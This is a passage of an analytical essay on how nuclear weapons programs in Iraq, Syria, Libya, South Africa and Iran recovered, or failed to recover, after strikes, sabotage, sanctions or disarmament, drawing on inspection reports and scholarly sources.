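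Iraq had come closer to finishing a weapon design than to producing its own material. Braut-Hegghammer writes that it "stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability." IAEA inspectors thought it could have finished a design by the end of 1991 if it had solved certain problems. According to Albright and Hamza, Tarmiya could not have produced its first 15 kilograms before 1992, and then only if it was fed uranium that was already slightly enriched. Reiter reports that Jafar expected the centrifuges in 1993 or 1994.

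Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, sees it as a success for Israel. He argues that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which was harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Reiter replies that inspections and French control of the fuel would have kept Iraq from getting much plutonium anyway, and that unsolved problems of weapon design would have delayed either kind of bomb. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees with both, finding that the raid lengthened Iraq's technical route to a bomb but also created the determination to follow it.

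According to Reiter, the program had 400 scientists and $400 million before it expanded, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward. If those figures are roughly right, the survivors of 1981 made up at most about 6% of the later staff. They mattered because they could lead and teach, but money, recruitment and foreign suppliers provided nearly everything else.

### What the bombing of 1991 missed

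The air campaign of January and February 1991 did far more damage than the Israeli raid. It devastated much of Tuwaitha and largely destroyed both electromagnetic plants. It also hit the plant that extracted Iraq's uranium from phosphate ore, the conversion plant near Mosul, and Al Athir, where Iraq planned to design and assemble weapons.

But the attackers did not find or target the centrifuge site at Rashdiya or the planned production site at Al Furat. After 1981, Iraq had learned to hide its work. Reiter writes that Iraq asked the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, how to disguise and scatter its facilities, and that it stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to avoid suspicion.

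There are signs that Iraq began to recover almost at once. By its own account, it started moving evacuated equipment back to Rashdiya in March 1991 and had not finished when it accepted the UN cease-fire resolution in April. Albright and Hamza also cite Iraqi documents, finished in about May, that called for moving salvaged equipment to Tarmiya to process the reactor fuel. The first inspectors reached Tarmiya in late May, and Albright and Hamza think the inspectors unknowingly stopped this work. The evidence is thin, because moving equipment is not the same as restarting a program, but it suggests that the bombing alone might not have ended the Iraqi effort.

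Over the next few years, inspectors dismantled much of what the bombing had left intact. They seized parts of the electromagnetic machines in the summer of 1991. Iraq then admitted to the program and dug up large quantities of buried equipment for destruction. Inspectors demolished Al Athir in 1992 and closed a uranium mine. The highly enriched fuel that Iraq had meant to use for its first weapon also left the country.

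### Keeping the team together

Iraq tried to save its knowledge while it was losing its equipment. At the end of May 1991, Kamel ordered staff to collect everything that would show a violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also ordered that a senior scientist keep at least one complete set of the nuclear documents, along with some equipment. Scientists took apparatus to universities and set up laboratories there. One university refused a laboratory because it feared that inspectors would find it.

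In March 1992 the government formally dissolved the main weapons organization. It sent most of the staff, often in whole groups, to the Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's arms factories. By the late 1990s the chemists were at one company, the materials scientists at another and the uranium metallurgists at a third. Staff at the chemists' company purified phosphoric acid and separated rare metals, using processes similar to those for extracting uranium. Other former weapons staff helped repair the oil refineries, telephone exchanges and power stations that the war had damaged.

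One scientist from the old program told the Iraq Survey Group that Kamel meant to keep the researchers together for a future weapons program. The group wrote that the transfers were consistent with preserving knowledge for a future program or "with simply utilizing Iraq's technical expertise in areas where it was most needed," and said elsewhere in the same chapter that it had found no clear indications of intent. Yet the chapter's key findings describe the transfers as "a bid to retain the intellectual core" of the program, which is a firmer claim than the evidence supports.

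Saddam's decisions give conflicting evidence about whether he wanted to revive the program. Around March 2001, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission asked him to bring the former researchers back, and he refused because the arms factories needed them. In 2001 or 2002, according to the minister who ran the factories, Saddam ordered the same official to keep nuclear scientists together and have them ready for numerous new projects. The minister did not know what the projects were.

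Iraq also struggled to keep its former nuclear staff content. In about 1997 that minister, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, abolished their extra pay. A former scientist said that so many people were leaving the Atomic Energy Commission by 1999 that Saddam raised salaries and forbade scientists to leave their posts. The government also restricted foreign travel. Albright and Hamza called most of these scientists "virtual prisoners." Such rules can keep scientists in the country, but can't keep them practicing skills that their new jobs don't use.

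The clearest attempt to train successors was a project to build a rail gun, which fires a projectile with a powerful electric current. It began at the Atomic Energy Commission in 1999 under Khalid Said, who had led weapon design before 1991. Its official purpose was to shoot down the American and British aircraft patrolling Iraq's skies, but its laboratories worked on high-speed photography and X-ray pictures of fast-moving objects, both also useful for developing a nuclear weapon. A scientist on the project said that Said wanted to train a new generation in applied physics, and another source compared working there to attending a seminar. Investigators also found a proposal for recruiting and training students over ten years.

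The rail gun was a poor substitute for weapons work. At best it fired a 28-gram plastic projectile at 885 meters per second, about as fast as a rifle bullet, and it turned only 1 to 3% of its electrical energy into motion. The laboratory lacked the instruments to measure how materials behave under extreme pressure, so its tests consisted mainly of firing at steel plates. One colleague thought Said, who was near retirement, wanted to impress Saddam. Amir al-Sadi, Saddam's former science adviser, guessed that someone had invented the project to get funding, and thought the new generation of scientists could not distinguish showing that an idea worked from being able to produce it. The Survey Group found no link to a renewed weapons program but judged that the project preserved relevant skills.

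### The blueprints in the garden

In 1991 Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge program, hid its best surviving documents, a complete set of workable blueprints, at his home along with several components. Kamel reportedly approved the hiding place that year, and Saddam's son Qusay reportedly confirmed the order in 1992. Obeidi, who later wrote the memoir *The Bomb in My Garden*, said nobody contacted him about it again. He handed the blueprints and components to US-led forces in mid-2003.

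The Survey Group could not establish that the government still knew about the cache or planned to use it. Al-Sadi said scientists who kept such things at home were acting on their own. A second scientist, from the electromagnetic program, had hidden technical reports, patents, high-purity materials and a measuring instrument near his house. He said no one had told him to, though he believed his superiors knew.

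With Obeidi in Baghdad and his drawings buried nearby, Iraq had both the explicit knowledge and the person who best understood it, but it lacked almost everything else. According to the Survey Group, a revived centrifuge program would have needed new development and testing of the manufacturing technology, thousands of machines, experience in running them, and tons of uranium gas to feed them.

In 1998, Albright and Hamza estimated that Iraq would need three to seven years to produce its first 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium if it still had to buy equipment, build a factory and test its centrifuge, but only two to three years if all the buying and testing were already done. Obeidi's cache would have covered only part of that preparation, because Iraq would have needed machine tools and a tested production line as well as blueprints. Even a fully prepared program would have needed at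 least two years to make the centrifuges and bring the plant into operation.

The Survey Group concluded overall that the program ended in 1991 and "the intellectual capital decayed in the succeeding years." It based this on the fall in Iraq's economy, the scientists' other duties and the effort needed to retain them. Nobody measured the loss, for example by having Iraq's former centrifuge engineers build a centrifuge in 2002 and comparing it with their work in 1990, so how much skill they had lost is unknown.

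### What stopped Iraq?

Iraq's situation after 1991 differed from its situation after 1981 in almost every way that could affect rebuilding.

| | After June 1981 | After early 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | One reactor | Most nuclear sites and, later, most remaining equipment |
| Survived | Staff, two laboratories and an older reactor | Staff, many documents and some hidden equipment |
| Foreign supply | Iraq could buy equipment and designs | UN sanctions restricted imports and oil income |
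| Inspectors | None at the secret sites | Intrusive inspections until 1998 and again from late 2002 |
| Saddam's priority | A secret weapons program | An end to sanctions |
| Result by | 1991: several thousand staff, no weapon | 2003: no program |

Destroyed equipment can explain a long delay, but probably not twelve years without an attempt. Albright and Hamza estimated that Iraq would need three to seven years, so a determined effort begun in 1991 could have produced a bomb's worth of material, or close to it, before the end of the decade. But the estimate assumes that Iraq could import several key items and that inspectors would not notice, so it can't be used to separate the effect of the lost equipment from the effects of sanctions and inspections.

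Sanctions hurt Iraq badly at first. From late 1996, however, a UN program allowed Iraq to sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and Saddam's government learned to exploit the program. The Survey Group estimated Iraq's illicit income from the early 1990s to 2003 at more than $11 billion. By 2002 Iraq was buying machine tools for Tuwaitha and planning a production line for magnets. If lack of money had been the main obstacle, Iraq should have tried to restart enrichment, but the investigators found no attempt. Iraq may still have been unable to find anyone willing to sell it specialized centrifuge equipment.

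Comparing the two periods when Iraq had no inspectors helps isolate the effect of inspections. In the spring of 1991, before inspectors arrived, Iraq seems to have begun rebuilding its program. From late 1998 until November 2002, after the UN withdrew its inspectors, it apparently made no such attempt. The presence of inspectors therefore cannot fully explain why Iraq did not rebuild, though their earlier work had removed the equipment that made a quick restart possible in 1991. Sanctions were in force both times, but in 1991 Saddam believed they would not last.

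This change in Saddam's calculation is the best explanation for the quiet years after 1998. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, another chapter of the Survey Group's report, his main goal from 1991 to 2003 was to have sanctions lifted without endangering his rule, and starting any banned program would have risked his progress. He still wanted to restore Iraq's weapons capability after sanctions ended, but there was no written plan. The evidence comes largely from interviews with imprisoned officials, many of whom feared prosecution and had reason to deny knowing about any weapons work. Investigators checked these accounts against captured documents where they could.

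Saddam's priority depended partly on the other causes, because he wanted to escape sanctions that the UN had imposed. Charles Duelfer, who directed the Survey Group's work, told the US Senate in October 2004 that sanctions both restricted Iraq's imports and gave Saddam a reason not to pursue banned weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004).

Lost skill is the hardest explanation to test, because it would show in failed attempts and Iraq did not attempt a restart. Engineers who were out of practice would have slowed a restart, and by 2002 some of the senior people had reached retirement age. But former officials gave other reasons when they explained why a restart had been impossible, and did not stress lost skill. Al-Sadi cited the destruction of equipment and facilities, and Jamal Jafar, who had designed one of the centrifuges, cited the conditions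 in Iraq in 2002.

Most plausibly, war and inspections removed the equipment, and sanctions then made it hard to replace and gave Saddam a reason to wait. The experts' fading skills would have mattered more if sanctions had ended and he had ordered the program restarted. We can't tell from one country's history how much each cause mattered, but the case does show that having many surviving experts, documents and a leader who still wants the weapon is not enough to bring a program back.

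### How retained experts came to look like a revived program

Many outside observers expected Iraq's experts to rebuild the program after 1991. In 1998 Albright and Hamza called the experienced staff Iraq's "core asset" and reported that the old teams were still together and not significantly smaller. They concluded that if Iraq obtained highly enriched uranium from abroad, it could make a nuclear device within two to twelve months of deciding to, probably closer to two.

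Later events do not refute that conclusion, because it was about ability and had a condition that Iraq never met. Albright and Hamza's mistake, however, was to believe that Iraqi scientists had continued design work and small experiments since the war, and their two-month figure relied on this. They acknowledged that inspectors had found no evidence of banned activity, but correctly pointed out that this was different from having evidence that there was none. This distinction did not show that secret work was under way, and the Survey Group later found no sign that Iraq had worked on weapon design after 1991.

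US intelligence agencies made a similar inference with far greater consequences. In a joint estimate in October 2002, most judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. But they also treated Iraq's efforts to rebuild its staff of weapons experts as a sign of revival. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it found the case unconvincing.

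The Survey Group concluded that the best explanation for the tubes was a program to make 81-millimeter artillery rockets. Some details were puzzling, such as why Iraq wanted tubes of higher quality than the rockets seemed to need, but the Group attributed these largely to bureaucratic habit and weak domestic manufacturing. Some of the new machine tools at Tuwaitha had also looked suspicious, but former employees who chose and installed them described them as cheap, poorly made and likely to break.

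In March 2005 a presidential commission reported that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It blamed the nuclear error mainly on the agencies' failure to understand why Iraq wanted the aluminum tubes. More generally, it found that analysts had started by assuming Iraq was hiding weapons and had in effect demanded proof that it was not. By that standard, a nuclear scientist who stayed in a government job counted as evidence of a program, although Iraq had several other reasons to employ him.

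Even Huwaysh, the minister in charge of most of the former nuclear staff, misread the signs. He saw Saddam meeting nuclear scientists more often, raising their pay and asking after "my people," and he knew that Said was involved in buying the new machine tools. He suspected, without concrete evidence, that Saddam had run out of patience with sanctions and wanted to restart the program. If Huwaysh could not tell from watching the staff whether Saddam was only retaining them or restarting the program, foreign analysts had little chance of doing so.

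Evidence about uranium gas, factories and enrichment halls would have been more useful than evidence that a team of experts was still on the payroll, because enrichment requires all three and employing experts requires none of them. David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group's search before Duelfer, said in 2004 that the UN's long-term monitoring would have detected a restart of the nuclear program. Inspectors could look for enrichment facilities when they returned in November 2002, but the invasion ended their work four months later.

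## What happens when the knowledge was imported or deliberately given up?

Iraq's nuclear specialists were Iraqis living in Iraq, so their government could still call on them after the bombing. Other programs have depended on people outside the government's control. North Koreans helped Syria build a reactor, and Libya bought an enrichment plant piece by piece from a smuggling network. South Africa, by contrast, had its own scientists build its bombs, and its government later chose to dismantle the weapons. If surviving know-how were enough to revive a program, South Africa should have found it easy to rebuild, and Syria and Libya should have found it hard. None of the three rebuilt its program.

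### The reactor at al-Kibar

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. US intelligence officials told reporters the following April that it had been a reactor for making plutonium, and that Syria had started building it in about 2001 and nearly finished. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), describes dozens of handheld photographs taken at the site. The officials had matched the windows, doors and ducts in these photographs to satellite pictures of the building.

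The reactor was designed to use graphite to slow neutrons and gas to carry away heat. It could run on natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) gives its likely heat output as 25 megawatts or more. Such reactors make a little under a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so 300 days at 25 megawatts would have produced almost 7 kilograms. That is more than a sophisticated weapon needs, although Syria would still have had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel.

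The US officials said contacts between North Korean nuclear staff and senior Syrians began in about 1997. Senior staff from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center, visited Syria several times before construction began, and in 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site. The openings for fuel and control rods in the top of the Syrian reactor were arranged like those at Yongbyon, and only North Korea had built this kind of reactor in 35 years. The officials also showed a photograph, taken in Syria, of the head of Yongbyon's fuel factory with the head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission.

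Syria denied that the building was a reactor and that it had any nuclear cooperation with North Korea. The American account also warranted caution, since the same agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq a few years before. In 2011 the IAEA still described North Korea's role as an allegation.

Inspectors have since confirmed much of the rest. They visited al-Kibar in June 2008, after Syria had demolished and buried the ruins, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely and concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Syria then blocked the investigation for most of the period before Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that samples taken in 2024 at three places connected with the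 reactor also contained processed uranium. By then, the new government had agreed to give inspectors unrestricted access.

In July 2026 the Syrian government told the IAEA about another site, which Assad's government had never declared. Inspectors had to tear down walls there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026), and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Fuel rods made up 55 tonnes of this, according to Zappei's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026). Those rods were roughly one full load for a reactor like Yongbyon's. Excavation at al-Kibar had meanwhile uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. On September 9 the IAEA's board voted unanimously to end its investigation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear Activities*.

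These findings make the American account of North Korea's help more credible, because US officials were right about the parts that inspectors could check. The findings do not establish who did which part of the work. The officials said Syrians built the reactor with North Korean assistance, while the Los Angeles Times describes it as built by North Korea. If Syrians did most of the work, they learned a great deal from it, and that knowledge remained in Syria after Israel bombed the reactor.

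### What could Syrian staff do alone?

The nuclear work Syria admitted to was very small. A pilot plant at Homs, set up with United Nations help in 1997, purified phosphoric acid and produced yellowcake as a by-product. IAEA inspectors saw a few hundred kilograms of yellowcake there in 2004. Syrian scientists later acknowledged turning some of it into tens of grams of uranyl nitrate, a uranium compound, at a small research reactor.

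The hidden stock weighed about a million times as much as the uranyl nitrate. Making its 73 tonnes of uranium metal would have taken roughly 86 tonnes of yellowcake, and the amount inspectors saw at Homs was at most about 1% of that. Either Syria had produced far more yellowcake than it showed them, or most of the uranium came from abroad.

The Jerusalem Post reported in September 2026 that the IAEA had established that a plant in Syria made the reactor's fuel. This is the best evidence that some Syrians had acquired an industrial skill. But it is unclear who ran the plant, and the photograph of Yongbyon's fuel manager in Syria suggests that North Koreans may have set it up or supervised it. One of the three related sites was for "planned reprocessing activities," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). If plutonium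 separation was still only planned, Syrian staff could not have practiced it at full scale.

Syrian engineers had no chance to practice running the reactor either, because Israel destroyed it before anyone loaded the fuel. They could have learned to pour the concrete and install the cooling pipes, but not to start the reactor, change its fuel or find a fault while it was running.

In 2008, Syria told inspectors that al-Kibar could not have been a reactor, partly because the country had too few qualified people. It also said the area lacked electricity and treated water, but the IAEA accepted neither claim about the area. The claim about people was also self-serving, but it may have been true, since a country short of reactor engineers has good reason to bring them in from abroad.

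### Why Syria did not build another

Nobody has reported evidence of a second reactor. Syria blew up the remains of the first on October 10, 2007, covered the debris with earth and put a light metal building on top. It rerouted the cooling pumps to a water treatment plant. Its Atomic Energy Commission had been buying large amounts of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation, and asked the supplier to stop deliveries after the strike. If the barite was for nuclear buildings, as the IAEA suspected, Syria gave up at least part of its construction plans almost at once.

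The lack of any sign of rebuilding is more convincing now than it was under Assad, because the new government has no obvious reason to keep his secrets. Inspectors visited two more locations in August 2026 and found no nuclear material or equipment, though they were still waiting for environmental sample results.

Syria lost less than it appeared to in 2007. It still had its engineers, its fuel and some equipment salvaged from the ruins, but it no longer had a reactor. The first one had taken about six years to build with foreign help. If Syria had started again immediately and worked at the same speed, it would have finished in 2013, two years into its civil war.

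Syria would probably have needed North Korea's help again to rebuild. According to US officials, a high-level North Korean delegation came to Syria shortly after the strike, and North Korean advisers probably helped assess the damage, so North Korea was still involved. But in April 2008 the United States made the relationship public, partly to press North Korea to account for its nuclear dealings. After that, another large shipment would have been much harder to hide.

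Syria's government may also have lost interest, or decided that Israel would just bomb the next reactor. The 55 tonnes of fuel rods behind the walls aren't evidence either way, because a government would have kept them if it hoped to start again or if it was afraid of inspectors finding them.

Braut-Hegghammer anticipated an outcome like this in her 2011 brief for International Security. She suggested that a state with a young program may find the cost of rebuilding unacceptable and struggle to find anyone willing to sell it sensitive technology. A state that has mastered the whole process needs less time to rebuild, and its officials and scientists have more invested in doing so. Syria fits the first half of her hypothesis, but the civil war would also have stopped many programs more capable than Syria's.

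### Libya bought a plant it could not run

Libya relied on foreigners even more than Syria did. Its supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked on Urenco's centrifuges in the Netherlands in the 1970s and then led Pakistan's enrichment program. He later sold the technology through a network of businessmen and workshops in several countries. Dennis writes that Khan apparently promised Libya a "turn-key system" for producing nuclear weapons, which would have included the equipment for machining the uranium or plutonium core.

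On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its banned weapons programs, and American and British teams soon began flying equipment out. The Libyans told the IAEA that they had received 20 complete centrifuges of an older type, along with parts for about 200 more, and had ordered 10,000 of a newer type. They had installed one group of nine machines but never fed uranium gas into it. In 2002 they dismantled the equipment and packed it into boxes. Many parts for the newer centrifuges had arrived, but not the rotors, which are the parts that spin and are among the hardest to make.

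Libya also had plans for a bomb, but its officials told inspectors that nobody in the program was competent to evaluate them and that they would have had to ask the supplier for help. They said they had not even checked whether the plans were genuine. The plans were reportedly for the same Chinese design that Pakistan had received in the early 1980s and needed several years to turn into a weapon. The two countries apparently held much the same explicit knowledge, but Pakistan had specialists who could use it.

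Pakistan was also making its own enriched uranium, which gave it a reason to study the plans. Libya had no such reason yet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skill.

Purchased centrifuges are of little use to a buyer without experienced staff, because the buyer has to assemble and balance thousands of them, connect them with leak-free pipes and keep the rest running when some fail. Such a buyer also can't tell good parts from bad. Dennis suggests that Khan might knowingly have sold Libya slightly defective equipment, and that a foreign government could have wrecked the program by sabotaging the goods on the way. Even if everything had worked, Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skills to assemble a weapon. Dennis points out that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, had a history of buying advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could use.

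Libya had already gained little lasting know-how from a foreign expert it employed in the 1980s to develop a centrifuge. When his work ended in 1992, after about ten years, the Libyans still could not make a working centrifuge, though the IAEA thought they had gained some useful experience.

With ten more years and resident foreign engineers, Libya might have run a centrifuge plant. The network had trained some Libyans abroad, and most of the parts for the newer centrifuges arrived only in the last year or so before Libya surrendered its equipment. But the surrender came just as the network was collapsing. After Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, Libya had neither the machines nor anyone who could advise it on them.

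### South Africa took its own program apart

Unlike Libya, South Africa developed its own method of enriching uranium, which forced a gas containing uranium through specially shaped tubes at high speed. It used this method to produce weapons-grade material for more than ten years. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in March 1993 that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them all. The dismantling began in 1990, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The government also destroyed the papers on the weapons' design and manufacture before de Klerk made his announcement.

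Much of the capability remained after the papers were gone. The government kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, under IAEA inspection, and used some of it to make medical isotopes. It also kept the enrichment plant's operating records, which inspectors used to check how much uranium the plant had made, and it had a nuclear power station and a research center. The bombs were of the simplest type, in which a gun fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. The United States had used such a bomb on Hiroshima without testing it first. Experienced staff could probably have reconstructed this design from memory much more easily than that of an advanced warhead.

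In the early 1990s, South Africa probably had a shorter route to a bomb than Iraq did at any time after the Gulf War. It has not built another bomb, most likely because its governments have not wanted to. The Soviet Union had collapsed, the Cuban troops who had fought South African forces in Angola had left, and the apartheid government that had built the bombs was negotiating the end of its rule.

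Khan's network later drew on some of this expertise. Around 2000, it needed a system of pipes, valves and vessels to feed uranium gas into Libya's centrifuges and collect the enriched product. It ordered the system from people in South Africa who had worked for the country's old enrichment program or sold equipment to it. An engineering firm in Vanderbijlpark, south of Johannesburg, built the system from drawings the network provided. In September 2004, police found it packed in eleven shipping containers, having never left the country. A German and a Swiss engineer, both living in South Africa, later pleaded guilty to offenses connected with the order.

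About ten years after South Africa disarmed, these engineers could still build equipment for an enrichment plant. They could even build it for centrifuges, which had not been South Africa's main method, because any plant that enriches uranium gas needs clean, airtight pipework. But the case is weak evidence about the rest of South Africa's know-how. Nobody asked the engineers to design a weapon, and their system never reached Libya, so we don't know whether it would have worked in a real plant.

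The designers' skills have had much longer to fade. A weapons engineer who was 40 when South Africa began dismantling its bombs is 76 in 2026. Unless someone trained successors in secret, if South Africa's government wanted a bomb now, it would have its enriched uranium and its nuclear industry but few people who had ever built a bomb.

### What unmaking a program takes

South Africa got rid of its weapons and the papers describing them but left many of the people and much of the industry in place. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023), a political scientist at the University of York, asks how much more a state would have to give up before it could not easily reverse course. He treats a weapons program as a system of four elements: materials, competencies, institutions and meanings. Meanings include shared beliefs about what the weapons are for and whether it is right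 to have them.

Disconnecting the elements is not enough, because they can lie dormant and somebody can put them back together, which is easier if they have worked together before. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on how technologies disappear. In weak decline, a state has stopped making or using a technology but still has nearly everything it would need to resume. In strong decline, the materials or the people who knew how to use them are gone, and starting again is very difficult. Ritchie accepts that even after strong decline, a disarmed state could probably build nuclear weapons again if it were determined to do so whatever the time, difficulty and cost.

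His best example of a drift from weak to strong decline is the United States, which stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 but from 1993 required its laboratories to be ready to conduct a test within two to three years. The laboratories ran exercises, assessed their readiness every year and kept a list of retired staff to call back. In 2021 a study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the country would still struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A former associate director of Los Alamos said the testing process "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed."

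That was in a country that still employed thousands of weapons scientists. One Air Force officer counted fifteen specialties that an underground test requires, from drilling to nuclear chemistry, and argued that the country no longer had the expertise to combine them. Employing experts in a field evidently does not preserve the ability to perform an operation they have stopped doing, even when the government pays them to stay ready for it.

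Ritchie also argues that ending a program requires creating new institutions as well as closing old ones. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States tried to keep former weapons scientists from selling their skills. It paid for research centers in Moscow and Kyiv to give them civilian work, and it supported new businesses in Russia's closed nuclear cities. The programs did not reach everyone. Dennis describes a former Soviet weapons scientist who apparently taught Iranians to make the electronics for fast-acting detonators. South Africa's engineers present the same problem, since dismantling the bombs did not stop anyone from hiring the people who had supplied the program.

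Ritchie acknowledges that his account is weaker because no established nuclear power has disarmed, although he says South Africa comes close. He relies instead on evidence from a country that lost parts of its program while trying to keep it, and a government that wanted to lose the knowledge might do so faster. Ritchie also does not say which of his four elements matters most. In South Africa, the decisive change was probably in what he calls meanings, because the government stopped believing it needed the bomb while it still had the people and uranium to make one.

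### Comparison with a home-grown program

A program that a country has developed and run itself, such as Iran's centrifuge industry, would be in a different position after a strike than any of these three.

| | Syria after 2007 | Libya after 2003 | South Africa after 1991 | A home-grown program after a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the experts live? | The most experienced were probably in North Korea | Mostly abroad, in the supplier's network | At home | At home |
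| Have they operated the process? | Not the reactor, which never ran | Only a few machines, without uranium | Yes, for over ten years | Yes |
| Do suppliers remain? | North Korea, under closer watch | No, the network collapsed | Yes, some local firms | Yes, unless the strike also hit the workshops |
| Does the government still want the capability? | Unknown | No | No | Often, and the strike may give it a new reason |

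A government can order its own experts back to work, as Saddam Hussein did with Jafar in 1981, but it has to persuade or pay foreign ones. The experts' operating experience affects how many mistakes they will repeat. Suppliers can make up for a shortage of domestic experts or experience, which is how Libya hoped to succeed with few experts of its own. None of these advantages will produce a weapon if the government no longer wants one.

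Three countries are too few to show how much each condition contributes, especially as the conditions tend to occur together. Libya, for example, lost its equipment, its supplier and its government's support within a few months. Of the three nuclear programs, only Syria's lost a site to an air strike, and we don't know what Syria's leaders wanted after 2007. In September 2026 Grossi said the Assad government's intentions "cannot be judged." If Assad had decided against another reactor, we can't tell from Syria's failure to build one whether its engineers could have.

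It would be useful to have a case of a government that lost an imported plant and still badly wanted a weapon. The closest example is Iraq after 1981, which could not replace its French reactor but had its own physicists, money and willing European suppliers. Syria also lost a reactor it could not have built alone, but it had far fewer specialists and only one supplier, which was under close international scrutiny.

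## How fast did Iran recover from losses before June 2025?

Iran and Libya bought centrifuges from the same smuggling network. Libya never got its machines to enrich uranium, but Iran copied the old Pakistani type it had bought, renamed it the IR-1, and learned to make and run thousands. Iran then lost equipment five times between 2009 and 2021, once under the 2015 nuclear deal and four times to sabotage or suspected sabotage. Assassins killed several of its scientists from 2010 on, but most of its experts survived every loss. Recovery took from about two months to more than five years, depending mainly on whether Iran had spare machines or another place to work.

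### A thousand broken centrifuges

In June 2009 Iran was enriching uranium in 4,920 centrifuges at Natanz, and another 2,132 were installed but running empty (Albright and Shire, 2009, *IAEA Report on Iran*). By November it had installed 8,692. Then, by late January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) in one section of the plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded from IAEA data that Iran had replaced about 1,000 broken machines.

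They suspected Stuxnet, which attacks the devices that control the speed of motors. An IR-1's rotor normally turns about 1,064 times a second. Stuxnet sent commands to raise this toward 1,410, close to the speed at which the aluminum tube breaks, and returned the controls to normal after 15 minutes. About 27 days later it slowed the motors for 50 minutes. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

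The evidence that Stuxnet caused the breakage is good but circumstantial. The speeds in its code match those of the IR-1, and Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. But Albright and his co-authors could not confirm that Natanz used the control devices that Stuxnet attacks. Bad parts could also have broken the machines, since up to 10% of IR-1s fail each year.

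Iran recovered within about a year. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell below 4,000 around the end of 2009, then rose to about 6,000 by late 2010 or early 2011, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), the Washington research group that Albright heads. That was more than in June 2009. Production of low-enriched uranium rose even in the months when the machines were breaking.

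Much of this speed came from spare capacity at the plant. In late 2009 more than half of the installed centrifuges were not enriching uranium, so Iran could raise the number in use without building many new ones. The plant's designers had also expected frequent failures and made broken centrifuges easy to replace. Iran replaced them with centrifuges of the same type.

Experts disagree about whether Stuxnet delayed Iran at all. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that it did little damage and may even have helped Iran. She accepted that the program might have grown faster without it, but saw no setback in the data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*. She thought the attack made Iran protect its sites more carefully while the rest of the world wrongly believed the program was in trouble. Albright's institute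 thought Stuxnet had slowed the Natanz plant's expansion in 2010 without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011).

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Barzashka compared Iran's output with its own earlier output, while the institute compared the plant with what it might have become, which nobody can observe directly. A plant that has recovered its old output may still be behind where it would have been. The replacements also used up materials, and CBS News reported that Iran was thought to have limited supplies of some of the metals it needed for centrifuges. A second loss of the same size might therefore have taken longer to repair.

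### Centrifuges in storage

The 2015 deal took equipment out of use without damaging it. From January 2016, the deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz and to keep no more than 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium. Iran put thousands of other centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring. The number of installed advanced centrifuges, the models Iran developed after the IR-1, also fell sharply.

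The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the deal's limits. The IAEA recorded Iran's subsequent steps in its regular reports, including *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Iran's uranium stock passed the limit on July 1, 2019. Iran began enriching to 5% on July 8, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and began enriching to 20% in January 2021. By May 2021 it had about 3,241 kilograms of enriched uranium, 16 times the limit.

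These dates reflect Iran's decisions more than how fast it could rebuild. Iran needed no new plant for the change to 5%, so it notified the IAEA only one day ahead. It also didn't have to bring centrifuges back to Fordow. A table of IAEA findings compiled by Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (2021) lists 1,020 IR-1s installed there in February 2018, when Iran was still keeping to the deal.

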